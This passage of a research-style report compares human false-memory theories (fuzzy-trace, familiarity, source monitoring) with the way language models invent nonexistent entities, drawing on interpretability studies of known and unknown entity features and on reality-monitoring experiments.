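Language models also retain both exact text and general patterns. Orhan's models could distinguish a sentence from its paraphrase after only two exposures. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that models reproduced more training text word for word when the text had appeared more often, the model was larger, or the prompt included more of the original passage. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that a passage that appeared ten times in the training data was generated about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once.

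A model can't store all its training text in this form. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that estimate applies to OLMo-7B, its seven billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits, or roughly a hundredth of a bit for each token in Dolma. Even well-compressed text needs far more. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more data than they could memorise, the models retained less about individual examples and generalised more.

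A language model can therefore retain a famous speech almost word for word, while retaining mainly a pattern from thousands of small film festivals, each with a host city, a founding year and a few prizes. The invented "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" fits that pattern well, so on this view it resembles a gist-based lure.

But a finding in *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) doesn't fit this analogy. Small models trained on made-up biographies first learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then levelled off while the attention circuits needed for recall were forming. They learned which facts belonged to which person only after those circuits had formed.

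The models began making confident errors about people who were not in the training text at the same time as they learned facts about the people who were. If gist caused these errors, they should have been worst earlier, when the models had learned only the general patterns. The timing makes sense because a model that has learned only that the biographies mention 200 equally common birthplaces will give each one a probability of 0.5%. Once it has learned to get a birthplace from a name, an unfamiliar name can trigger the same process, and the model then gives one city with much more confidence.

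According to fuzzy-trace theory, exact memory protects people against false memory. In these models, however, the ability to recall specific facts appeared at the same time as the confident errors. Recall and invention may therefore rely on the same mechanisms, as Cheang and colleagues' results for associated errors also suggest.

### Whether there are two traces in one set of weights

A model has only one set of weights, and training on a single sentence can change many of them. The model doesn't store gist in one part and exact text in another. The analogy could still hold, because fuzzy-trace theory is mainly about how memories behave, and a single physical system could contain two separable kinds of information. It is harder to say whether gist has to be stored at all.

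Global-matching theories of human memory suggest that it doesn't. In MINERVA2, a model by Douglas Hintzman, memory contains only records of individual items, each a list of features. A test word activates every record according to their similarity, and the sum of those activations determines how familiar the word feels:

familiarity = Σ (similarity to record i)³.

Suppose someone studies fifteen words, including "bed" but not "sleep". "Bed" has a similarity of 1 to its own record and 0.4 to each of the other fourteen, so its familiarity is 1³ + 14 × 0.4³, or about 1.90. "Sleep" has a similarity of 0.5 to all fifteen records, so its familiarity is 15 × 0.5³, or about 1.88. An unrelated word with a similarity of 0.1 to each record scores only 0.015. "Sleep" therefore feels almost as familiar as a studied word, although memory contains no record of the general theme. Such theories can also explain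 false memories for nonsense words and abstract images, which have no established meaning or associations.

A model with only one kind of memory trace can also explain why repetition improves recognition and reduces false alarms. In *Familiarity Breeds Differentiation*, McClelland and Chappell (1998) describe a model in which each item has a detector that learns which features the item is likely to have. With more exposure, the detector becomes more exact, so it responds more strongly to the studied item and less to others.

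Spens and Burgess (2024) use two systems in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*. A network representing the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, quickly stores individual experiences. It then replays them to train a generative network, which learns their general structure and can reconstruct them. Details that the generative network can't predict stay in the hippocampal network for longer. The combined model produces errors like those in the word-list experiment, because the generative network fills in what usually goes with the studied words.

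A language model answering from its weights resembles the generative network without the fast store. The context window is closer to the fast store because it holds recent text exactly. This fits the small lure effects researchers found when the word list was in the context window. The comparison is limited because weights can also hold exact passages, and most chatbots do not retrain on their conversations each night.

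Researchers could test whether gist and exact detail are separable in a model by trying to damage each without the other. They might remove the exact wording of articles about real festivals, then check whether the model could still describe a typical festival and whether it classified more invented festivals as real. If every method that removed exact wording also removed the general knowledge, there would be little reason to speak of two traces.

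### Whether learning facts better prevents inventions

Recollection rejection works only when a person or model has a memory that conflicts with the false claim. A model that has securely learned that Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in *Obergefell* can use this fact to reject a question about why she dissented. But there is usually no fact that conflicts with the existence of an invented festival. Knowing about the Melbourne International Film Festival does not rule out a smaller one devoted to horror films. Better learning should therefore help more with false claims about real things than with claims about things that never existed.

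In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on made-up biographies and then taught them to answer questions about half of the people. Models trained on only one wording of each biography could reproduce the text but usually failed to answer questions about the other half. Models trained on several wordings and sentence orders answered most of those questions correctly.

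When Allen-Zhu and Li included several versions of only some people's biographies in the training text, the models also became better at answering questions about the others, whose biographies had appeared in a single form. The models had apparently learned a more useful way to store facts about people in general. But because all these people appeared in the training text, the experiment doesn't show whether variety helps models reject things they haven't read about.

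Learning more facts can increase errors elsewhere. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on a mix of questions it could and couldn't already answer. It learned the new answers slowly, and as it did, it made more mistakes on questions it could answer before. Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged their models' recall of facts about the old ones. These errors concern real or previously learned things, so they don't directly measure invention, but they suggest that adding facts late in training is a poor remedy.

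The evidence so far suggests that repeated and varied exposure to facts reduces a model's errors about them, and sometimes about other facts in the training text. It doesn't show that such exposure reduces invention about things the model has never encountered. Wang and colleagues' experiment with surnames suggests that it may increase such invention when the facts share a strong pattern. Developers also couldn't repeat every rare fact often enough, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) links a statistical lower limit on errors to the share of facts that appear only once in training.

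The island experiment could test this by training copies of a model on the same fourteen lantern festivals, but varying how many times and in how many wordings each appeared. If McClelland and Chappell's kind of sharpening occurs, copies that saw the fourteen more often and in more wordings should be less likely to accept the Oskel festival. If repetition helps only by supplying facts that contradict an error, it should make no difference here, because the training text contains nothing that rules out an Oskel festival.

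## Familiarity, and knowing that one does not know

When nothing in a model's training data rules out an Oskel Lantern Festival, the only clue that it doesn't exist may be that the name is unfamiliar. People use this kind of clue quickly and often well. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, gives the example of being asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents. Most people can reply "I have no idea" at once, without searching their memory for it.

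### Fast and slow decisions about ignorance

In 1981 the psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey proposed that people decide they don't know something in two stages. They first check whether they remember anything relevant. If not, they can say "I don't know" immediately. If they do, they have to examine what they remember, and may take a while to find that it doesn't answer the question.

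This predicts that telling people a fact is unknown should slow them down when they later say they don't know it, because they now have a relevant memory to examine. Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, tested this with short narratives. In some conditions, readers answered "don't know" faster when the narrative gave no information about the answer than when it stated that the answer was unknown. The speed of the faster replies was related to how familiar the question was.

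Familiarity can also mislead people about what they know. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews experiments in which researchers made unanswerable questions more familiar. People then took longer to say "don't know" and more often claimed to know the answer.

Most psychologists now think that people infer whether they know something from indirect clues. An older theory held that people have a directory of what they know, like the file directory that lets a computer report "file not found" without searching the files themselves. Language models have no such directory, so they too would have to rely on indirect clues.

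### When a question feels answerable

A feeling of knowing is the sense that one knows an answer before recalling it. Lynne Reder proposed that it comes from the familiarity of the question. In her experiments, people first judged how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in general-knowledge questions. Having seen the words made people more confident that they knew the answers, but no more likely to produce them. Bennett Schwartz and Janet Metcalfe later found that showing people words from the question raised the feeling of knowing, while showing them the answer generally didn't.

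Reder and Frank Ritter found the same thing with arithmetic. People had to decide quickly whether they already knew the answer to a problem or would need to work it out. Those who had practised 25 + 39 became more likely to claim they knew 25 + 46 or 25 × 39, which they had never seen. Reder and Ritter concluded in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992) that an early feeling of knowing does not come just from retrieving part of the answer.

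Koriat proposed a different clue, the amount of information that comes to mind during the search. In one experiment, people memorised four-letter strings such as BLMD. After an 18-second distraction, they reported whatever letters they could, then judged how likely they were to recognise the full string. Their confidence rose with the number of correct letters they reported (a correlation of 0.83) and with the number of wrong ones (0.76). But recognition was worse when they reported more wrong letters.

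People's confidence was still a fair guide, because about 90% of the letters they recalled were correct. But if a question is about something that doesn't exist, none of the details that come to mind can be correct, so their number is no guide. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) note in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions* that studies disagree about whether the accuracy of such fragments also affects the feeling of knowing.

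Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the two theories. They proposed that familiarity acts first and determines whether a person searches, and that the results of the search affect confidence only afterwards. In their experiments, questions that brought more information to mind produced more confidence mainly when the questions were also familiar. This held when people judged after a delay but not when they judged immediately, as expected if the search takes time.

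In one example, Israeli participants were asked, "In which U.S. state is Yale University located?" Nobody gave the right answer, Connecticut, but 42% gave a wrong one, and together they named at least nine states. Yale is famous, so people searched their memories for an answer, and American states are easy to think of.

### Features for known and unknown names

Language models also have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models.

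A hidden state mixes many kinds of information in one vector. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state x as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, usually called a feature, and each a is how active that feature is. The constant b is the same for every hidden state. Training minimises

(distance between x and the reconstruction)² + λ × (number of active features).

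The second term makes the autoencoder use few features at a time, so a single feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. Then they recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

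s = (share of known names with the feature active) − (share of unknown names with it active).

A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that worked for all four kinds of entity, so they chose the ones whose lowest score across the four kinds was highest. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random text. The best features were in the middle layers, starting around the ninth layer in the smaller, two-billion-parameter model.

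The table gives some of their examples from that model.

| "Known" feature active | "Unknown" feature active |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown, a made-up player |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

The features also behaved as expected on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these, and the "known" features less often.

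### Turning the signal up and down

To test whether the model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while it was answering. This is called steering, and it means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden state:

new x = x + αd.

They used the chat version of Gemma, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions it can't answer. Without steering, the model declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them. Turning up the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. The unsteered model declined a question about the nonexistent Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was turned up. They also edited the weights so that no part of the model could write along the "unknown" direction, which greatly reduced refusals.

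The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which Google later fine-tuned into a chatbot, so fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to use a familiarity signal it already had. The results were similar but weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Steering is good evidence that the signal affects refusal, but it's not a remedy for invention. Suppose known names score 2 for familiarity on average, unknown names score 0, and the model declines whenever the score is below 1. Subtracting 3 from every score would make the model decline almost everything, but the average scores would still be 2 apart. In signal detection terms, steering every name by the same amount changes the criterion but not the sensitivity. Turning up the "unknown" feature also made Gemma decline a question about a well-known basketball player. The steering vectors were about twice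 as long as the hidden state itself, so the results show that the signal can affect refusal, but not how strongly it normally does.

Ferrando and colleagues also found how the signal affects recall. As in the experiments by Cheang and colleagues, attention carried information about a person or song from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The parts of the model that do this attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the "unknown" feature reduced this attention, even for known names, and turning up the "known" feature increased it.

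This is quite close to Koriat and Levy-Sadot's theory, in which a question starts a search only if it is familiar. In both accounts, familiarity affects how much information the system retrieves, as well as whether it answers. A name that wrongly seems familiar could therefore make the model less likely to decline and also make it draw on whatever it associates with the name.

There may also be a counterpart to the later stage. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature in another Gemma chat model whose activity at the end of the question, just before the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well. In ordinary text, the feature was active on passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

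### Claude's default of declining

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke the model's activity into features and traced how the features affected one another on individual prompts.

By default, this model declines to answer. A group of features that favour replies such as "I can't answer that" is active whenever a user asks a question. If the model recognises the subject, a second group of "known answer" features suppresses the first, and the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answered basketball. It declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude usually claimed that he played chess.

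Errors arise when a name is familiar but the facts are missing. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and told it to answer "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. Claude named a famous image recognition paper that Karpathy did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The Israeli participants who placed Yale in the wrong state made much the same error.

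Neither error is false recall as this report uses the term, because the paper and the states all exist. But the same mechanism could produce an invented title if no real one was activated strongly enough. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the well-studied Batkin and Karpathy cases don't show how often such misfires occur.

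### Unfamiliar names that get an answer anyway

The small models that Cheang and colleagues tested made more errors about obscure people than about famous ones. Most of the errors about obscure people barely depended on the name, so there is little reason to think that a misfired familiarity signal caused them. If such a signal caused all false recall, models would invent facts mainly about well-known subjects and decline questions about obscure ones, which is what VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* concluded from the research on Claude.

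A model can therefore invent an answer because its familiarity signal is wrong, or because the signal is right but fails to stop it from answering. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that the second cause is common in Gemma. The chat model failed to refuse many questions about unknown entities, although its "unknown" feature was active on most such names. When they asked it "Are you sure you know" a particular player or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed its answers only slightly.

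Other work suggests that a signal can exist inside a model without controlling what it tells the user. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, gave Llama 2 7B headlines of BBC stories from 2020, which it had probably seen in training, and from 2024, after its release. A classifier that read the model's hidden states could tell the two groups apart about 80% of the time. The classifier may have relied partly on signs of the date, although the researchers matched the headlines for length and general meaning. On other tasks, they asked the model whether it could answer accurately, and it was overconfident.

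*Abstention Geometry*, a forum post, reports a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B. The model clearly represents whether a question can be answered, but this representation is separate from its tendency to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the most cautious models in PhantomBench, about real names as well as invented ones. That would make sense if its caution comes partly from something other than recognising what it doesn't know.

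A model can also claim not to know something it does know. In an August 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and that this sounded like a problem for grown-ups. Without that instruction, it gave the right answer, 3√3. The role made the model decline to answer, but presumably didn't change its knowledge of square roots.

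These studies extend the finding to several models, but none of them is large by current standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model, and Anthropic has since released several generations of stronger ones. A frontier model that rarely invents things might have a better familiarity signal, or it might just follow the signal more closely. We can't tell which is true from its rate of invention alone.

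### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar name

Made-up names like those in PhantomBench could easily trigger a familiarity signal, because they recombine parts of real names. Reder and Ritter's arithmetic problems also recombined familiar parts, as did the pairs that misled GPT-4.1 in the fan experiment.

But familiar parts don't always make a model treat a name as known. Gemma's "unknown" feature was active on "Turquoise Submarine", which is made of two ordinary words, and on "Wilson" and "Brown", which are both common names. "Turquoise Submarine" may be an unusually easy case because it differs from a single well-known title by one word. The "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" resembles hundreds of festivals without closely matching any of them, so there is no famous original to reveal the error.

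Researchers could test this by recording the "known" and "unknown" features on the invented names in PhantomBench. If misfires cause the inventions, the "known" feature should be more active on names that models describe than on names they decline to describe, and more active when a name's parts occur in more real names. If the "unknown" feature is equally active whether the model describes a name or declines, the problem lies in how the model uses the signal.

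The same measurements would help explain why GPT-OSS 20B usually denied that invented entities existed but still gave locations for most of them. The names were the same in both cases, but the hidden state of a name depends on the words before it, so "Where is the" might make the following name look more familiar than "Is there a" does. The signal may also stay the same, with the question changing only how readily the model declines to answer.

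Even a perfect familiarity signal wouldn't show that something doesn't exist. The unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues used to find their features were real players, films, cities and songs that the model had given no correct facts about, so the "unknown" feature marks only a lack of knowledge. This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models treat invented names much like rare real ones.

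To conclude that something never happened, people also need to know that they would have remembered it. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which people memorised a list of names. They were especially confident about whether their own name was on the list. Even when it wasn't, they were confident because they knew they would have noticed it. Similarly, a model could conclude that a major train crash never happened because it would have left many traces in the training text. The model couldn't rule out a small film festival this way, so the best answer would be that it doesn't know of one.

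### What "known" means when the test is two correct facts

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are imperfect, because a model may correctly guess facts about something it doesn't know, or miss the particular facts they asked for about something it does know.

Guessing could mislabel quite a lot of entities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are four questions about each entity and the model has a 20% chance of guessing each answer from clues such as the sound of a surname. Among the entities it knew nothing about, it would get at least two answers right for 18%, and these would count as known. It would get none right for 41% and exactly one right for the other 41%, which would be dropped. The "known" group can therefore include some lucky guesses. Such errors would usually make it harder to find a clean separation, so they don't undermine the high scores.

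A more serious difficulty is that the labels combine familiarity and knowledge, which psychologists worked hard to separate. Reder changed the familiarity of a question without changing whether people knew the answer. Ferrando and colleagues label an entity as known or unknown by whether the model answers questions about it correctly. A name the model has seen thousands of times would count as unknown if the model couldn't say anything correct about it, and a name with a single correct fact would be left out. The "known" feature is most likely to misfire on such names. The study shows that models distinguish names they can answer questions about from names they can't, but it doesn't show whether mere exposure to a name activates the feature.

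A version of Reder's experiment could settle this. Researchers could train a model on text that mentions some made-up people often and others rarely but gives no facts about them, such as long lists of meeting attendees. If the model then activated the "known" feature more strongly for the frequently mentioned people and invented more facts about them, familiarity alone would be enough to cause invention.

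### Names that a model invents itself

Ferrando and colleagues' prompts all named an entity, so their results don't directly explain invented references or software packages. A request for code to read a certain type of file contains no unfamiliar name for the model to detect. If the model recommends a nonexistent package, the package's name first appears in its answer, so the familiarity signal cannot have misfired on that name beforehand.

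The signal could still contribute when a request contains a name that the model rightly recognises. If someone asks for a paper by a famous psychologist, her name may suppress the model's tendency to decline even if it can't recall any of her papers. This would be the same error as in the Karpathy example, except that the title would be invented. The explanation doesn't fit the study by Linardon and colleagues as well, in which GPT-4o wrote literature reviews and invented more references on less-studied disorders. The model could probably recognise all the disorders by name, but its training data presumably included fewer papers on some of them. The risk may be greatest when a model is familiar enough with a subject to answer but can recall few of the works it needs to cite.

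The order in which a model writes also matters. Ferrando and colleagues measured familiarity at the end of a name, and a model generating a name reaches that point only after writing it. It might then recognise the mistake, as chatbots did when they noticed that the fish they had just printed was not a seahorse. That would fit Spracklen and colleagues' finding that most of the models they questioned could usually tell real packages from invented ones.

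## Source monitoring: where a remembered item came from

People can find a name familiar without knowing whether they met it in a newspaper, in conversation or in a daydream. Psychologists call the judgment of where a memory came from source monitoring, and many false memories look like failures of it. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* gives the example of a patient who has to remember the words "rabbit", "watch" and "truck". He later recalls the first two, and then "bicycle" comes to mind. After some hesitation he decides that he remembers the examiner saying it, mistaking the source of a word that had only come to mind.

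### How people infer a source

In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced reality monitoring, the process of distinguishing what one perceived from what one only thought or imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the idea to distinguishing between sources of any kind, such as what one saw and what one read.

According to the source monitoring framework, memories carry no label of origin, so people must infer the source from what a memory contains. *Monitoring what is real* lists the main clues: sights and sounds, time and place, meaning and emotion, and traces of one's own thinking. If someone remembers how a news story sounded but not how it looked, they will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio. Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail and fewer traces of mental effort than memories of imagined ones.

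These clues are only reliable on average. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70% of the words a person heard leave a clear memory of a voice, and so do 20% of the words the person merely thought of. If there were equally many of each, the chance that a word with a clear voice was really heard is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78.

Someone who relied on the voice would usually be right, but would also accept a fifth of the words they had only thought of. The same way of judging produces both the correct answers and the errors, which is a basic claim of the framework.

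People usually judge the source of a memory quickly. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell explain that people sometimes reason more slowly, particularly when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, someone might vividly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that night.

The framework explains the word-list experiment much as the monitoring half of activation-monitoring theory does. People think of the lure and later mistake the thought for a word they heard. Memories of real items can make such mistakes more likely. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled one they had seen. The errors increased with the number of real objects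 it resembled.

### Names that become famous overnight

Larry Jacoby and his colleagues showed in 1989 that people can mistake the familiarity of a name for fame. Participants read aloud nonfamous names such as "Sebastian Weisdorf", then tried to pick out the famous names from a list that mixed the old names with new ones. *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* (Buchli, 2026) reports that they judged about 12% of the old nonfamous names to be famous when tested immediately and 16% when tested a day later. The researchers proposed that the names still seemed familiar the next day, but participants had forgotten where they had read them.

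Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, used distraction to separate familiarity from memory of the source. They had 64 students read aloud a list of famous and nonfamous names. Half of the students also listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard three odd numbers in a row.

| Nonfamous names | Full attention | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
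| New names called famous | 13% | 14% |
| Old names called famous | 25% | 25% |
| Old names recognised from the first list | 60% | 39% |

Distraction made the students much worse at recognising the names they had read, but reading a name still made it seem famous just as much. In two further experiments, the students knew that the first list contained only nonfamous names, so anyone who remembered reading a name there could rule out fame. Distraction during either reading or the fame test again impaired recognition but left familiarity intact.

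Buchli's own experiments used daydreaming to weaken memory of the source. In one, 138 students studied 24 nonfamous names and then spent 90 seconds reading a textbook aloud, drawing the layout of their own home, or drawing their parents' home. Next they studied a list of famous names. On the fame test, the group that read aloud called 22% of the old nonfamous names famous, compared with 42% for the group that drew their own home and 51% for the group that drew their parents' home. Every group called 18% or 19% of new nonfamous names famous, so daydreaming had not simply made people readier to answer "famous". Buchli argues that imagining another place makes it harder to recall the setting in which one read the names. She notes that some students may have recognised a name but assigned it to the wrong list.

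The earlier proposal to train a model on long lists of made-up meeting attendees would be a false-fame experiment for models.

### Asking people where they learned something

If people make these errors because they don't consider the source, asking them about it should help. In a later experiment by Jacoby's team, asking people for the source of each name did greatly reduce false fame. Buchli also describes an experiment in which daydreaming no longer increased false fame once people had recalled their thoughts and feelings from the first part of the session.

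Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found in 1989 that asking people for the source of a memory could also reduce eyewitness errors. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports a similar test of 128 older adults. They looked at a picture and then read a description of it, which for half of them contained false details. On a yes/no test, the misled group claimed more often than the others that these details had been in the picture. On a test that asked for the source of each item, the misled group made this error no more often than the others.

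Practice at judging sources helps young children too. Thierry and Spence showed some events live and others on video to 36 children aged three and four. They then trained some children to judge the source of other events, and gave the rest practice in recognising those events. The children with source training answered misleading yes/no questions about the original events more accurately.

Asking people to identify a word's source can increase false recognition of the lures in word lists. *False recognition occurs more frequently during source identification than during old-new recognition* (2001) reports three experiments in which people falsely recognised more words when they had to identify the source than when they only had to judge whether a word was old. Norman and Schacter (1997), in *False recognition in younger and older adults*, asked people who claimed to "remember" a word to write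 down exactly what they remembered about hearing it. This did not significantly reduce false claims to remember the lures.

One likely reason for the difference is that misled eyewitnesses did read about the false detail, and a question that mentions the text can remind them of that. Nobody spoke the word "sleep", so listeners have no such memory. Asking which of two voices said a word may even suggest that one of them did, just as asking about "the" broken headlight suggests that there was one. An invented festival, like the lure, has no true source.

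### Whether a model can tell its own words from the user's

A model can confuse sources in two ways. It can mistake its own earlier words for the user's, even though both are in its context window, or it can mistake a detail it has just composed for a fact it learned in training. False recall of nonexistent things depends mainly on the second kind of confusion, but the most direct experiment so far tests the first, measuring whether models can identify who supplied a word in a conversation.

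Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open-weight models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4. On half the trials, a model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. On the other half, it received one word and a blank to fill with a second word of its own. It then labelled the second word "external" (supplied to it) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. The pairs came from 36 of the lists that psychologists use to create false memories.

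In the first experiment, the models judged the source of each word right after writing it. They identified their own words perfectly, which was easy because the prompt with the blank was still in their context. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from about chance to 100%, and most of the errors followed a failure to copy the word.

Copying failures make those scores hard to interpret. If a model replaces a supplied word with one of its own and labels it "internal", the label is true of the word it wrote, but the researchers count it as an error. They acknowledge that the question makes little sense in such cases. When Gemma 3 12B had to do everything in a single reply, it failed to copy 63% of the supplied words but correctly labelled all the words it did copy. When the same tasks came in separate turns, it copied about 90% of the words, but only 53.5% of its labels for those words were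 correct.

### What happens after a delay

In the second experiment, a model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs. It then saw only the first word of each pair and had to judge whether the second had been supplied or whether it had generated the word itself. In half of the runs, it received feedback after every trial. During the test, this feedback included whether its last answer was right and what the correct source was. Ranjan and colleagues collected 72,000 judgments in 4,800 runs.

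| Delayed test | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

Guessing between the two answers would give 50%. Ranjan and colleagues connect the better score on supplied words to Johnson and Raye's theory, in which perceived items leave more sensory and contextual detail. But a model that defaults to "external" when it can't identify the source will also score well on supplied words and badly on its own, which seems to explain much of the result. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near zero, meaning they could hardly distinguish the two kinds of word. One version of Gemma 3 27B labelled all its own words "external" in 376 of 400 runs.

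On average, feedback removed the models' bias towards answering "external" without making them more accurate. Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ is about 0.4 without feedback and 0.3 with it, while the criterion for answering "internal" falls from about 0.5 to 0. The models may have learned from the feedback only that about half the words were their own.

Feedback also had opposite effects in different models, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 70B could tell the sources apart without feedback, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. With feedback, its d′ after 10 pairs rose to 2.3. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95 with feedback, meaning it systematically gave the wrong label. Reversing its answers would have made them fairly accurate, so it had some information about the source but used it backwards.

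Confidence was almost no guide to accuracy in the delayed test. Within the same run, the average confidence of correct and incorrect answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Correct answers had 0.06 points higher confidence than incorrect ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate with feedback after 10 pairs, but it then gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones more often than not. This was partly because it gave different levels of confidence to supplied words and its own. Among the supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide to accuracy.

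Feedback also made the models much more likely to miscopy supplied words, especially when there were more pairs. Ranjan and colleagues warn that corrections meant to reduce errors could therefore add new ones. But feedback also made the conversations much longer, which could explain the extra miscopying. The researchers left the maximum context length at the default of the software that ran the models. If some conversations exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out, and the models would have had to guess them. Llama's good results suggest that lost pairs can't explain all the errors, at least in the shorter conversations without feedback.

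As in the word-list tests on models, the pairs stay in the context window unless the conversation exceeds its limit, so the experiment measures how well models find and use information in a conversation more than how well they remember. Llama 4 has the most parameters of the six models but did no better than some of the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that performance depends on how many parameters a model uses at once, since Llama 4 uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. That is a guess, because they tested only one model of this type. None of the six is close to the most capable current models.

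People more often mistake an imagined word for a real one when it is closely related to what they saw. The models, by contrast, copied related words slightly more accurately, probably because they would have predicted those words anyway.

### Why ordinary training may discard sources

A model could identify every speaker in a conversation and still be unable to tell whether it had learned about the Delta Air train crash or made it up. Ordinary training arguably makes this failure inevitable by discarding information about where each fact came from.

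Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for recording which document the token came from. But it still preserves some information about sources, especially for things that people often cite. Knowing the source of a text often helps with prediction, so a model that can tell a court opinion from a fan forum will predict both better. Many texts also name their sources. A model can attribute "To be or not to be" to *Hamlet* because thousands of documents do so.

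Next, the argument points to how training changes the weights. In the simplest form of training, the final weights are

w = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ),

where w₀ is the starting point, gᵢ is the adjustment calculated from batch i, and η sets the size of each step. Adding up the adjustments loses the record of which batch contributed what, much as a bank balance doesn't show the individual deposits. This is a good reason to doubt that a model can name the source of an arbitrary fact. It does not follow that training leaves no trace of whether the model has met something at all. Orhan's experiment and the one with BBC headlines both found such traces.

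The final claim in the argument is that a model produces recalled and invented details in the same way, as likely next tokens. Cheang and colleagues' results support this for errors with strong associations, but not for most errors about obscure people. Some inventions therefore differ from recalled facts inside the model, even if the words look the same.

According to the source-monitoring framework, human memories also lack labels recording where they came from, yet people usually judge sources well. A model without such labels might therefore still be able to monitor sources. That depends on whether its hidden states contain clues that distinguish recall from invention, and whether it uses those clues when it answers.

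### Training models to cite what they learned

Developers could also try to restore the missing information, as Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues did on a small scale in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They gave each document in a synthetic training set an identifier and trained a model on the text and identifiers together. They then taught it to answer questions with a fact and the identifier of the document that supported it. The model learned to cite its training documents, but it was important to vary how those documents presented their contents, as it was when Allen-Zhu and Li trained models to answer questions about made-up biographies.

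This would make many claims easier to check, because a reader could open the cited document. But a model could still invent things, including the identifiers, since they are also sequences of tokens. If asked about a nonexistent festival, it could produce an identifier that belongs to a different festival or to no document. Developers would have to train it to answer that no document supports the claim, and then test it on invented names. It is also unclear how well the method would work on trillions of training tokens, where a common fact may appear in thousands of documents and a rare one in a single forum post.

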